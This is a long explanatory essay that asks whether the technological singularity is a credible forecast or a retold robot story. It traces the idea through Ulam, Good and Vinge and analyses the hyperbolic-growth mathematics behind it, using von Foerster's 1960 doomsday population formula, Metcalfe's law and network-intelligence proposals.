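# Is the technological singularity a credible prediction or an old robot story?

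## What is the technological singularity, and what is the argument about?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. That intelligence could be in a computer, in a network of computers together with its users, or in an altered human brain. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, gave the idea its standard form and put dates on it. Vernor Vinge worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction, and the idea has belonged to both academia and science fiction ever since. People who expect a singularity point to something that keeps growing, such as computer power or the number of links between people and machines, and ask where that growth will lead. People who doubt it often reply that it repeats an old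 story in which robots outgrow their builders.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a finite or well-defined value. For example, 1/x is 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that something similar happens in models of black holes. When a model compresses all the mass into an infinitesimal volume, the calculated gravitational pull tends to infinity, and the result is no longer physically useful. Physicists who get an infinity usually conclude that the theory no longer applies there.

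The borrowed word can mean that a quantity becomes infinite at some date or that a model stops working, and one can happen without the other. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it never reaches infinity. A quantity that doubles every ten years is about a thousand times larger after a century and about 10^30 times larger after a millennium, which is absurd but still finite. Only growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking, which mathematicians call hyperbolic, can reach infinity on a particular day. Exponential growth in technology therefore doesn't imply a singularity, unless the word means only that our models will fail.

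Mathematicians themselves seem to have borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics. The earliest well-known use is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Stanisław Ulam had been friends for 25 years with von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who did founding work in game theory and computing. He recalled a conversation between them that centred on the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that history seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which life could not continue in the form people were used to.

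Ulam didn't quite credit von Neumann with the phrase, though writers often do. He put a remark of von Neumann's in quotation marks one sentence earlier, but summarized this conversation between the two of them in his own words. He had also drafted the article quickly. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer at the Institute for Advanced Study, Ulam (1957) described the draft as uncorrected and "written in haste", but he still had time to make changes. The conversation surely happened, but it is unclear which of the two men came up with "singularity".

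"Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. For example, as x approaches zero, e^(1/x) grows without bound from the positive side but shrinks to zero from the negative side. Ulam never explained whether he meant the technical sense. But a page later he described how von Neumann used his enormous knowledge of history to guess at the future, and called the method "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its values are known, and singularities obstruct it. So Ulam plausibly had the failure of extrapolation in mind at least as much as any runaway quantity.

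Ulam also roughly assessed von Neumann's forecasts and found them mostly right, amazingly so, about the political events that led to the Second World War and the military events during it. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and he was wrong. His early link to the singularity is of some historical interest, but it is very little evidence that the prediction is credible.

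Others had drawn the curve before him. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind long-range AI forecasts, cites the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams took the rate at which coal output doubled and generalized it into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". At this stage the singularity is a claim about rates of change, and neither Adams's law nor Ulam's sentence involves robots or thinking machines.

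### Good adds a machine

The British statistician I. J. Good brought the thinking machine into the argument with his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

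Much of the argument rests on the definition. A machine that beats every human at designing machines can presumably improve on a machine that humans designed. But the definition doesn't settle how big the improvement is, or whether the next one is easier or harder to make. If each gain is half the size of the last, the machines keep improving, but by less and less, and there is no explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is stronger than his premises allow.

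In a 1959 lecture at IBM, Good had already described using a capable enough machine to design a better one. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces his note on the paper's origins, which lists talks in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to an engineers' meeting in January 1963, a first draft that April, and a lightly amended version in May 1964. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and right after the passage on the explosion he remarked that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Vinge left out that remark when he quoted the passage 28 years later.

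### Vinge's singularity

Vinge combined the two ideas. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. There it occurred to him that once people built an intelligence equal to their own, the creative drive would soon no longer come from them, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He then wrote a short column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

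He wrote in the column that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Half of the surviving passage is about the problem this makes for novelists. He argued that an honest extrapolation can no longer reach an interstellar future, so a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to slow progress. Oddly for a forecaster, he was surer that greater intelligence would arrive than of how it would come about. Fisher and Severini note that he called the process impossible to predict as yet, and also unimportant.

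The 1993 paper fills the gap with four routes:

1. Somebody builds a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, along with its users, wakes up as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. The interface between people and computers becomes so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

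Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, which is fair up to a point. Suppose each of the four routes had a 30% chance of working. If they were independent, the chance that at least one works would be about 76%. But they aren't independent. Vinge himself wrote that every route except the biological one depends largely on better computer hardware, so if hardware stalls, the other three all become less likely to work. With these made-up numbers, the chance that at least one works is therefore somewhere between 30% and 76%.

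He expected a sudden change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at roughly the speed of natural selection, which tests changes on real bodies. Humans can work through a "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Something that could do this much faster than humans would open a second gap of the same kind, after which, as in Good's argument, the smarter entities would produce still smarter ones on a shorter timescale. He also thought no one could prevent this, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country banning it would only let someone else get there first. Fisher and Severini identify this appeal to competition as the main addition since 1983.

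Charles Platt, another science fiction writer, had complained that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge responded by giving specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

Vinge also described how his prediction could fail. Hardware might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that each new generation of chips demands. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever wake up. One cause might be that single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, so the machines of 1993 could be short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. At a 1992 workshop of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants had expected machines to match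 the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority thought neurons might be that much more powerful. Storytellers don't usually explain how their predictions could fail. Because Vinge did, at least part of his paper is a forecast in the ordinary sense.

Vinge's case for unknowability is weaker. He separated "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order. In his example, it's doubtful that a dog's mind run at very high speed would arrive at any human insight, even after a thousand years of doggy living. An unknowable future would require strong superhumanity, and he supported that with analogies. The hardware trend he relied on for his dates is at best evidence about speed and capacity. In 1995 he still gave unknowability as the reason for the name "singularity", telling *Wired* that things are "completely unknowable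 beyond that point", in an interview that Elon University keeps in its collection of predictions.

Vinge also knew that his singularity differed from the one in Ulam's article. He thought von Neumann meant normal progress that gets faster and faster. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. He believed that without it, the world would only get a glut of new technology that it never properly absorbed.

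### One word, several claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson hosted a written symposium on Vinge's idea, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used his contribution to clear up confusion about the vocabulary. He found at least three separate claims in circulation: that technological development becomes extremely fast (verticality), that somebody creates minds well beyond the human (superintelligence), and that beyond some point nobody can know what happens (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three. If the first two came true but the future stayed partly predictable, people could say either that a singularity had happened and Vinge had been wrong about it, or that no singularity had happened. Bostrom called the choice between these descriptions a purely verbal question, but still thought people should answer it before they argued.

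He distrusted the claim that the world after the singularity would be unpredictable. This claim is much stronger than it looks, because it means that we can know nothing about that world, and so would have no reason to steer towards a good outcome. He also thought it was probably false, because a superintelligence would likely spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light, and one could learn a lot about its behaviour by asking what values its makers had given it.

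The writer Damien Broderick offered another classification, which he credited to the transhumanist writer Anders Sandberg. It gives the singularity three possible meanings. The first is a transcension, in which people become something unknowable by augmenting themselves or moving their minds into computers. The second is an inflexion point, the steepest part of an S-shaped curve, after which progress slows down. The third is a prediction horizon, the date after which people can't foresee or understand much of what is happening. Sandberg considered transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it tempts people to stop thinking, much as believers do when they attribute something to the will of God. Hanson made a similar complaint in his contribution. He thought the future would be as hard to foresee as usual, but not impossible, and he asked Vinge to withdraw the word "unknowable".

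These distinctions change what counts as evidence. A chart of rising computer power may support verticality, but it fits an inflexion point equally well while the curve is still rising. A brilliant new AI system supports superintelligence but doesn't show how long the growth will last. A prediction horizon is the easiest claim to support, because it requires only that people fail to foresee things, which happens often. Some writers have accordingly argued that a singularity has already happened, because our networked lives would have baffled earlier generations. The list has since grown, and by 2013 Sandberg was counting nine overlapping versions, according to Fisher and Severini.

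### The forecast and the robot story

The case for the singularity can rest on extrapolating existing trends, with no robot involved. The clearest version is in the part of Vinge's paper on what he called intelligence amplification, which covers networks and interfaces. He thought this was very likely easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. Of the projects he listed, he judged the worldwide Internet to be moving fastest and thought it might bring on the singularity first. He already saw a "group mind" at work on Usenet, a discussion network where computer administrators helped one another maintain systems that he believed would otherwise have collapsed under their own complexity. Connectivity, bandwidth, stored information and computer speed were all rising, and millions of intelligent people were online. If those trends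 continue far enough, the argument goes, people and machines together will outthink any person.

That argument is respectable, but it has a weak step. Vinge inferred the intelligence of the combination from its links, bandwidth and storage, which people can measure, but nobody was measuring the intelligence itself.

The opposing position starts from the idea's resemblance to older stories. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), which appeared in *Fortune* five months after Good finished amending his paper, linked the fear of the computer to the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction magazines. It traced that fear to an age-old worry that the human mind will overreach itself. Another example is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and depicted a robot revolt. SF Encyclopedia cites Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872)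 for a prophecy that machines would come out on top, and describes the usual singularity as transcendence without the mysticism. A character in a Ken MacLeod novel calls it "the Rapture for nerds". Vinge was open about the connection to science fiction. His bibliography lists Frank Herbert's *Dune*, Greg Bear's *Blood Music* and two of his own stories, and he suggested that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the idea's concrete impact.

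On this view, the likeness is a reason for caution, because when a forecast shares its characters and ending with a story people have enjoyed for generations, there is a fair chance that the story is what persuades them. This criticism fits Good's machine, which may or may not be docile, much better than it fits Adams's coal figures or Vinge's account of Usenet. Burck cited the old stories but still took the computer seriously. He thought it was the first invention to show something of what we call intelligence in people, and that it was therefore giving the ancient fear some basis in reality.

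Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether the forecast is credible, which depends on growth rates, engineering, and whether smarter designers really would produce runaway improvement. The second is whether the story is derivative, which depends on who published what and when, and can mostly be settled without knowing anything about computers. The third is whether being derivative should lower anyone's confidence in the forecast. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. But if many people believe a claim mainly because it makes a good story, their belief is poor evidence that it's true.

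The novelist David Brin, a contributor to Hanson's symposium, answered yes to both of the first two questions. He placed the singularity in a long tradition of bright people putting their faith in transcendental dreams, alongside Marxism, eugenics and the 1950s enthusiasm for nuclear power. In the same piece he called a singularity highly likely. His first reason was that the alternative was too awful to accept, which isn't evidence that a singularity will happen, but his two views are compatible.

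## How can growing interconnection be extrapolated to infinity?

Vinge counted rising connectivity among his reasons to expect a singularity. People are tempted to extrapolate extravagantly from growing networks because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of members. In a network of n people, each person can pair up with n − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. So 10 people have 45 possible pairs, 100 people have 4,950, and 1,000 people have 499,500. In a large network, doubling the members roughly quadruples the possible pairs.

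If a network's membership doubles every ten years, the number of pairs of members quadruples every ten years. This is faster exponential growth, but the number is still finite at every date. To get an infinity, one has to assume that additional links make the network grow faster, and counting pairs can't establish that causal claim.

### From pairs to infinity

If each member brings in new members at a steady rate, growth is proportional to the number of members, so dn/dt = kn, where dn/dt is the growth per year and k is a constant. The solution is n = n0 e^(kt), where n0 is the starting number. With n0 = 1 (one million people, say) and k = 0.01 a year, n doubles about every 69 years but, as with all exponential growth, remains finite at any given time.

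Now suppose that growth is proportional to the number of pairs, which is close to n²/2 in a large network. Absorbing the half into the constant gives dn/dt = kn². Each member now brings in new members at a rate of kn, which rises as the network grows. Dividing both sides by n² shows that 1/n falls by k every year, so 1/n = 1/n0 − kt and n = n0/(1 − k n0 t). At t = 1/(k n0), 1/n reaches zero and n has no finite value.

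With the same starting figures, both networks begin by growing at 1% a year:

| Year | Growth proportional to members | Growth proportional to pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 87.5 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | no value |
| 101 | 2.75 | −100 |

The doublings in the right-hand column take 50, 25 and 12.5 years. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 100 years. This is hyperbolic growth, and it is the only sense in which growing interconnection leads to infinity.

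### Does value grow with the number of pairs?

The usual support for the pairs assumption is Metcalfe's law, which holds that the value of a network is proportional to the square of the number of its users. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, was selling network equipment. He argued that costs rise only in proportion to the number of devices, so a big enough network is worth more than it costs.

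*A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (2005), by Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly, objects that the law treats every link as equally valuable. Most people on the Internet will never exchange a message with most of the others, and wouldn't miss the chance. Odlyzko and Tilly suggested instead that your second most valuable contact is worth half as much to you as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. In a network of n users, the total value of your contacts, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows like the logarithm of n, so the value of the whole network grows like n log n. When a network grows from a million users to a billion, its value rises a millionfold by Metcalfe's law and about 1,500-fold by theirs.

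They also argued from history. If Metcalfe's law were true, two networks of equal size would double their combined value by connecting, so their owners should be eager to do it. But network companies have often refused to connect with rivals, or have demanded payment. Metcalfe defended his law in 2013 by fitting it to Facebook's revenue over its first decade, but revenue is a rough stand-in for value. Even if a network's value is proportional to the square of its membership, the network can stop growing because nearly everyone has joined.

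If growth followed the n log n rule, there would be no singularity. The equation dn/dt = k n ln n has the solution n = n0^(e^(kt)), which grows faster than an exponential but is finite at every date. With k = 0.01 and a starting value of 2, the first four doublings take about 69, 41, 29 and 22 years. Later doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time still grows without limit. With the same k and starting value, growth at kn² would reach infinity in year 50. A shrinking doubling time is therefore necessary for a singularity but not sufficient.

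An even more modest assumption is that each person has time for only so many contacts. Then the number of links in use is proportional to n, and growth that depends on those links is only exponential. But *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) points out that a singularity occurs if the growth rate rises with any positive power of n, however small. If growth is proportional to n^1.01, for example, the network in the table still diverges, though not until year 10,000. Whether the formula reaches infinity therefore depends on an exponent that nobody can determine by counting links.

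### Adding resistance

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, made a more general objection in Hanson's 1998 symposium. He said that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular, and that such a term always exists because nothing works perfectly. Power and support fail, and people who get left behind may become hostile.

His point is easy to check on the pairs equation. With resistance as the second term, it becomes dn/dt = 0.01n² − 0.0001n³. The resistance cancels only 1% of the growth at n = 1, half at n = 50 and all of it at n = 100, where the network levels off. Early growth hardly changes. The network reaches 2, 4 and 8 in about years 51, 76 and 90, compared with 50, 75 and 87.5 without resistance. It passes 50 around year 103 and 99 around year 108, after which it can barely grow.

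Benford concluded a little too quickly, because not every resistance prevents the divergence. If the drag grows only in proportion to n, say 0.005n, it postpones the divergence from year 100 to about year 139. To prevent it, the resistance has to grow faster than the growth it opposes. On a finite planet some resistance eventually will, but the levelling off could come soon or after enormous change. Early data won't settle which, because in year 75 the network that will level off is only about 5% smaller than the one that will diverge.

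### The population that should have become infinite

People have tried the pairs equation on real data, most famously on human population. In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

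Their argument was that interconnection could make a human population grow faster as it got larger. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete, so more flies usually means slower growth. But people can communicate and form coalitions. If the links between them were strong enough, the whole population would act like a single player in a game against nature. More people would make a better coalition, which would improve living conditions and so speed up growth.

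They assumed that the growth rate depended on some power of the population and let the data choose the power. They used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. This is almost exactly the hyperbolic formula. It makes growth proportional to N to the power 2.01, compared with 2 in the pairs equation. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%, which is more than the gap between the two imaginary networks in year 75.

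The fitted date was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. According to Xataka's *El día que Claude y Microsoft están caídos en el planeta* (2026), *The New York Times* reported at the time that von Foerster had looked within that range for a suitable date and found a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday.

The article's subtitle says only that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over two millennia. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe population would become infinite. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that he had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. Von Foerster and his co-authors originally planned for humanity to "choke" to death on the appointed day, but settled on "squeezed".

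The article ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues from this that the authors expected such a limit, and that treating the date as a failed forecast misses the joke. He is probably right about the intention. But the formula was precise enough to test, the authors also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and other people took the equation at face value. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) records that it appeared in textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography, and that a chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963.

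### How the formula did

The formula worked very well for about thirty years. The table's population milestones up to 1999 come from Johansen and Sornette. The 2023 figure is the World Bank's, as used in Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
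| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

For decades the absurd formula, if anything, underestimated population growth. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that the economist Javier Birchenall, looking back at the formula in *Science* in 2026, found that it consistently beat conventional demographic projections, which kept predicting too little growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The bibliography on Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

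By then the mechanism had not worked for more than twenty years. Hyperbolic growth requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising. Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) found that the pattern of more people meaning faster growth broke down during the 1950s, and that from 1962 the growth rate consistently fell as the population rose. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts the peak at about 2.3% a year in 1963, while Johansen and Sornette put it at 2.1% in 1970. By any of these estimates, the growth rate began to fall within about a decade of the article.

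The total population took longer to fall behind the formula. In 1963 it was growing 2.3% a year, faster than the roughly 1.6% the formula required, so it was pulling ahead. Although the growth rate then fell, the population didn't drop below the formula's figure until around 1993. After that the gap widened quickly, because the formula required 3% growth by 1994 and 10% by 2017. When the predicted day came, in November 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people. A forecast can therefore look accurate long after the trend behind it has ended, at least if people check only the total.

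### Why it worked, and why it stopped

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of why it had worked, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Everyone can use one person's idea, so a larger population should produce more useful inventions. As long as food limits the population, better technology supports more people, who have more ideas. This makes the growth rate proportional to the population, which is the pairs equation again. Kremer compared it with population estimates going back a million years and found that growth rates had risen roughly in proportion to population for most of that time.

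He also had evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. When Europeans reconnected them after 1500, their ranking by technology broadly followed their size. These are only a handful of cases, and the regions differed in other ways, but they support the mechanism better than a good fit alone.

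The step from food to children failed. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog post on the episode, gives two reasons. First, biology limits how much a population can grow in a generation, however good the technology, and in 2017 the formula required the next doubling within five years. Second, couples in the twentieth century began to have fewer children than they could feed. IBTimes UK lists causes including easier access to contraception, education and jobs for women, and the growth of cities.

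The second reason explains the slowdown, because growth fell off long before it reached any biological limit. Kremer had allowed for something like this. In the fuller version of his model, people have fewer children once they become rich enough. Technology kept people fed, much as von Foerster had predicted. According to SciTechDaily, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is about the cut von Foerster had called for, and it fell without the "peoplo-stat" he had proposed.

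### Choosing a date

A defender of the method could reply that von Foerster had the right kind of curve but needed better data. Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the curve using population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is the population, because 1/N falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030, which is close to the 1960 result.

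But he found this pattern only in the data after 1700. Growth in the earlier millennia was much slower, and the curve that fits it doesn't diverge until the year 3130. Von Foerster and his coauthors had boasted that Elizabeth I, with the population evidence available to her, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's fit, she would have missed by about 1,100 years. Birchenall makes the same point with an observer in 200 BCE who, extrapolating from Neolithic trends, would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000.

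Researchers disagree about the shape of early population growth. Yakovenko finds it approximately exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds it hyperbolic from 10,000 to 500 BCE, the first of three hyperbolic episodes separated by transitions. Bystroff, in *Footprints to singularity*, fits the second millennium up to 1970 with a growth rate that itself grows exponentially. Such a curve gets extremely steep but stays finite at every date, so even the centuries that look most explosive don't require a formula that reaches infinity.

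The date is just as flexible. Johansen and Sornette fitted United Nations population data for the years 0 to 1998, and estimates of world economic output over the same period. Their estimate for both was 2052, give or take ten years. But they had tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as dates for the population curve and found that all three captured the acceleration. When they fitted a simple formula without fixing the date in advance, the result was 2078. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably nice fit with doomsday around 2100. A later date needs only a slightly different exponent, and the data are too noisy to show which combination is right. The 1960 margin of 5.5 years covered only the uncertainty within one formula, not the much larger uncertainty about which formula to use.

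David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, extrapolates economic output rather than population. Output is more relevant to a technological singularity, because falling birth rates needn't stop an economy that can replace workers with machines. Roodman fitted world output since 10,000 BCE with a model that includes random shocks, and the median date at which output became infinite in the model was 2047. The model also predicted faster growth in recent decades than actually occurred. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model had left something out, such as the natural resources that production uses up, and not as a forecast. His result is some evidence that economic growth has sped up over the long run and could do so again, but it doesn't support 2047 as the date of a singularity.

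*Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds the resistance after the fact, as a limiting term in von Foerster's equation, and again gets a reasonable fit to the population data. Yakovenko rounds off his hyperbola so that it peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines. His formula puts the peak at the date at which the original curve became infinite, so the date is more an assumption than a finding. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its current count of about 8.3 billion is already above Yakovenko's maximum, though he worked from World Bank figures that run slightly lower.

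### The quantity that is about to peak

In the 1998 symposium, Alexander Chislenko, who worked on artificial intelligence, suggested that people choose badly which growth curves to extrapolate. They first looked at the population explosion, which for a time followed the hyperbolic "law". When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed, they turned to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to peak. They then see all of history as preparation for the explosion of that one quantity, and forget that they were just as excited about a different one before. As an example of extrapolation, he recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as an average giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

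This is a good argument against being impressed by a steep curve. Of the many things people could measure, they notice the steepest, and an S-shaped curve is steep just before its middle. It is a weaker argument against any particular curve. Computer power was the fashionable quantity in 1998, and it has kept growing for decades since, so it was not about to peak, whatever Chislenko expected of it. A defender can also argue that as one quantity slows, another takes over, and the overall acceleration continues. But to make that a forecast, the defender would have to name the overall quantity in advance and measure it. Chislenko advised looking for the mechanism, since extending a trend without one is only "a mental exercise". Population growth shows why, because the best early warning that the formula would fail was the number of children people were having.

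### What an infinity means

When a growth formula gives infinity, it no longer applies, and it usually stopped applying well before that point. Infinities in models of black holes are read the same way. The pairs equation gives minus 100 members for year 101, which is impossible, and its infinite value for year 100 is no more credible. Such formulas also fail in the distant past. Von Foerster and his coauthors ran theirs backwards to find when there was exactly one human being, and got about 200 billion years ago, which is far longer than the age of the universe.

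In a more careful reading, Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that are never present in reality but foreshadow an important transition. This is sensible, because accelerating growth can't continue for long on a finite planet. But the mathematics doesn't show what the transition will be like. For population, people began having smaller families more than sixty years before the predicted date, and growth slowed.

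Vinge's prediction doesn't require anything to become infinite. When Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, asked him for *Wired* what a function going infinite had to do with a culture, Vinge talked about unknowability and didn't mention anything becoming infinite. His prediction could still hold even if every curve in this literature failed, but it would then depend on whether people, machines or networks of both can produce an intelligence greater than ours, and we can't determine that from the number of links between them.

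## Could a network of people and machines become the superior intelligence?

Anyone who favours connecting computers and people as the path to the singularity has to explain how connection would produce intelligence.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, offered an explanation before the Internet existed. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, the year he died, he described the Earth as having acquired a layer of life and then a layer of thought, the noosphere. He thought that throughout evolution, simple things join into more complex things that are more conscious than their parts. Cells had joined into animals with minds, and now people were joining too. Because the Earth's surface is finite, he expected a growing humanity to press together until its minds converged at what he called the Omega Point. In a 1947 essay, he counted radio, television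 and the first electronic computers among the means by which this was happening.

Teilhard's pattern has obvious exceptions. A rainforest contains an enormous number of interdependent living things, but hardly anyone thinks it is cleverer than an octopus. He also identified the Omega Point with Christ, so his confidence that humanity would get there didn't rest on biology alone. But he gave the network route its basic idea, that people are to the coming intelligence roughly what cells are to a person.

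### The Internet and Digital Gaia

Vinge's version is secular. In 1993 he urged designers of software for teams to treat the group's activity as a "combination organism". In *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), his notes for a computing conference, he asked what would happen if the Internet attained "unquestioned life and intelligence". *Signs of the singularity* (2008), his essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, described two network scenarios. In the Internet scenario, humanity together with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the Digital Gaia scenario, the network of tiny processors inside everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as one on its own.

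Vinge's 1993 scenario required networks to wake up, but by 2008 he required only that they be effective. The later test is better because people can observe what a network does but not whether it is awake. Someone still has to decide how effective the network must be.

The essay also allowed for a takeoff within hours. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, Vinge based this partly on the Slammer worm, a malicious program that infected most of the vulnerable servers on the Internet within about ten minutes in 2003. Slammer was a tiny, simple program. It is good evidence that a network can quickly spread something a person has written, but it provides no evidence that a network can invent something itself.

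Two years later, in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) called Digital Gaia a clear-cut and credible path. He thought people plus the cloud were already producing radical intellectual change, and he hoped that on this path something like humanity could guide what followed. But he also pointed out that there are only a few billion people, however good their networks get, while the machine side has much more room to grow. If he was right, the network route gradually becomes the AI route, as further gains depend more and more on better machines.

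The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was bolder in a book from the early 2000s, quoted on organism.earth's *Creating Internet Intelligence* page. He claimed that the Internet already had enough computing power for a distributed system that would surpass human intelligence in many ways. Since then the Internet has grown enormously without becoming such a system. The most capable AI systems came from companies that trained models on concentrated hardware, using text that people had put online, so the Internet mattered a great deal, but more as a source of text than as an intelligence itself.

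### Why a lone machine might not be enough

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that the network is the only place a superhuman intelligence could come from. His target in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) was the philosopher David Chalmers, who had analysed the singularity as an intelligence explosion like Good's. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A program that improves itself inside a closed system has to become more intelligent using only what it already contains.
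2. Intelligence depends on a constant, very rich exchange with the outside world through senses and movement.
3. A closed system has no such exchange, so it is like the philosophers' brain in a vat and can't reach superhuman intelligence.
4. A self-organizing network of humans, computers and other technologies does have it, because people and their instruments are in touch with the world everywhere.

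He concluded that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in this distributed form, which he called the Global Brain.

The first three steps are fairly plausible for most of what we would want a superintelligence to know. A computer cut off from the outside world cannot find out whether a new drug works, for example, however long it thinks. The steps are less plausible for subjects with fixed rules, such as chess, where the program AlphaZero became better than any human by playing against itself, given only the rules.

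The conclusion is too strong, though, because a machine doesn't have to stay in the vat. Its builders can give it cameras, robots, a laboratory, or just an Internet connection. Heylighen's best reply is that a machine with as much contact with the world as billions of people have would need so many connections that it would in effect be part of the global brain. That's fair, but by this definition any well-connected machine supports his view, even one that does nearly all the thinking itself.

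A 2011 post on a blog of the magazine Discover proposed a "Cybernetic Singularity", in which people gradually merge with their computers and nobody has to build a general AI. The main evidence was Advanced Chess, a form of the game promoted by the former world champion Garry Kasparov, in which a person with a computer could beat either a person or a computer alone. Generalizing from this, the writer expected computers to supply memory and calculation and people to supply creativity and abstraction, and saw smartphones, cochlear implants and bionic eyes as early steps towards joining the two. Because the merger would be slow and widely shared, no augmented person would get far ahead of the others, and there would be no sudden runaway growth in intelligence.

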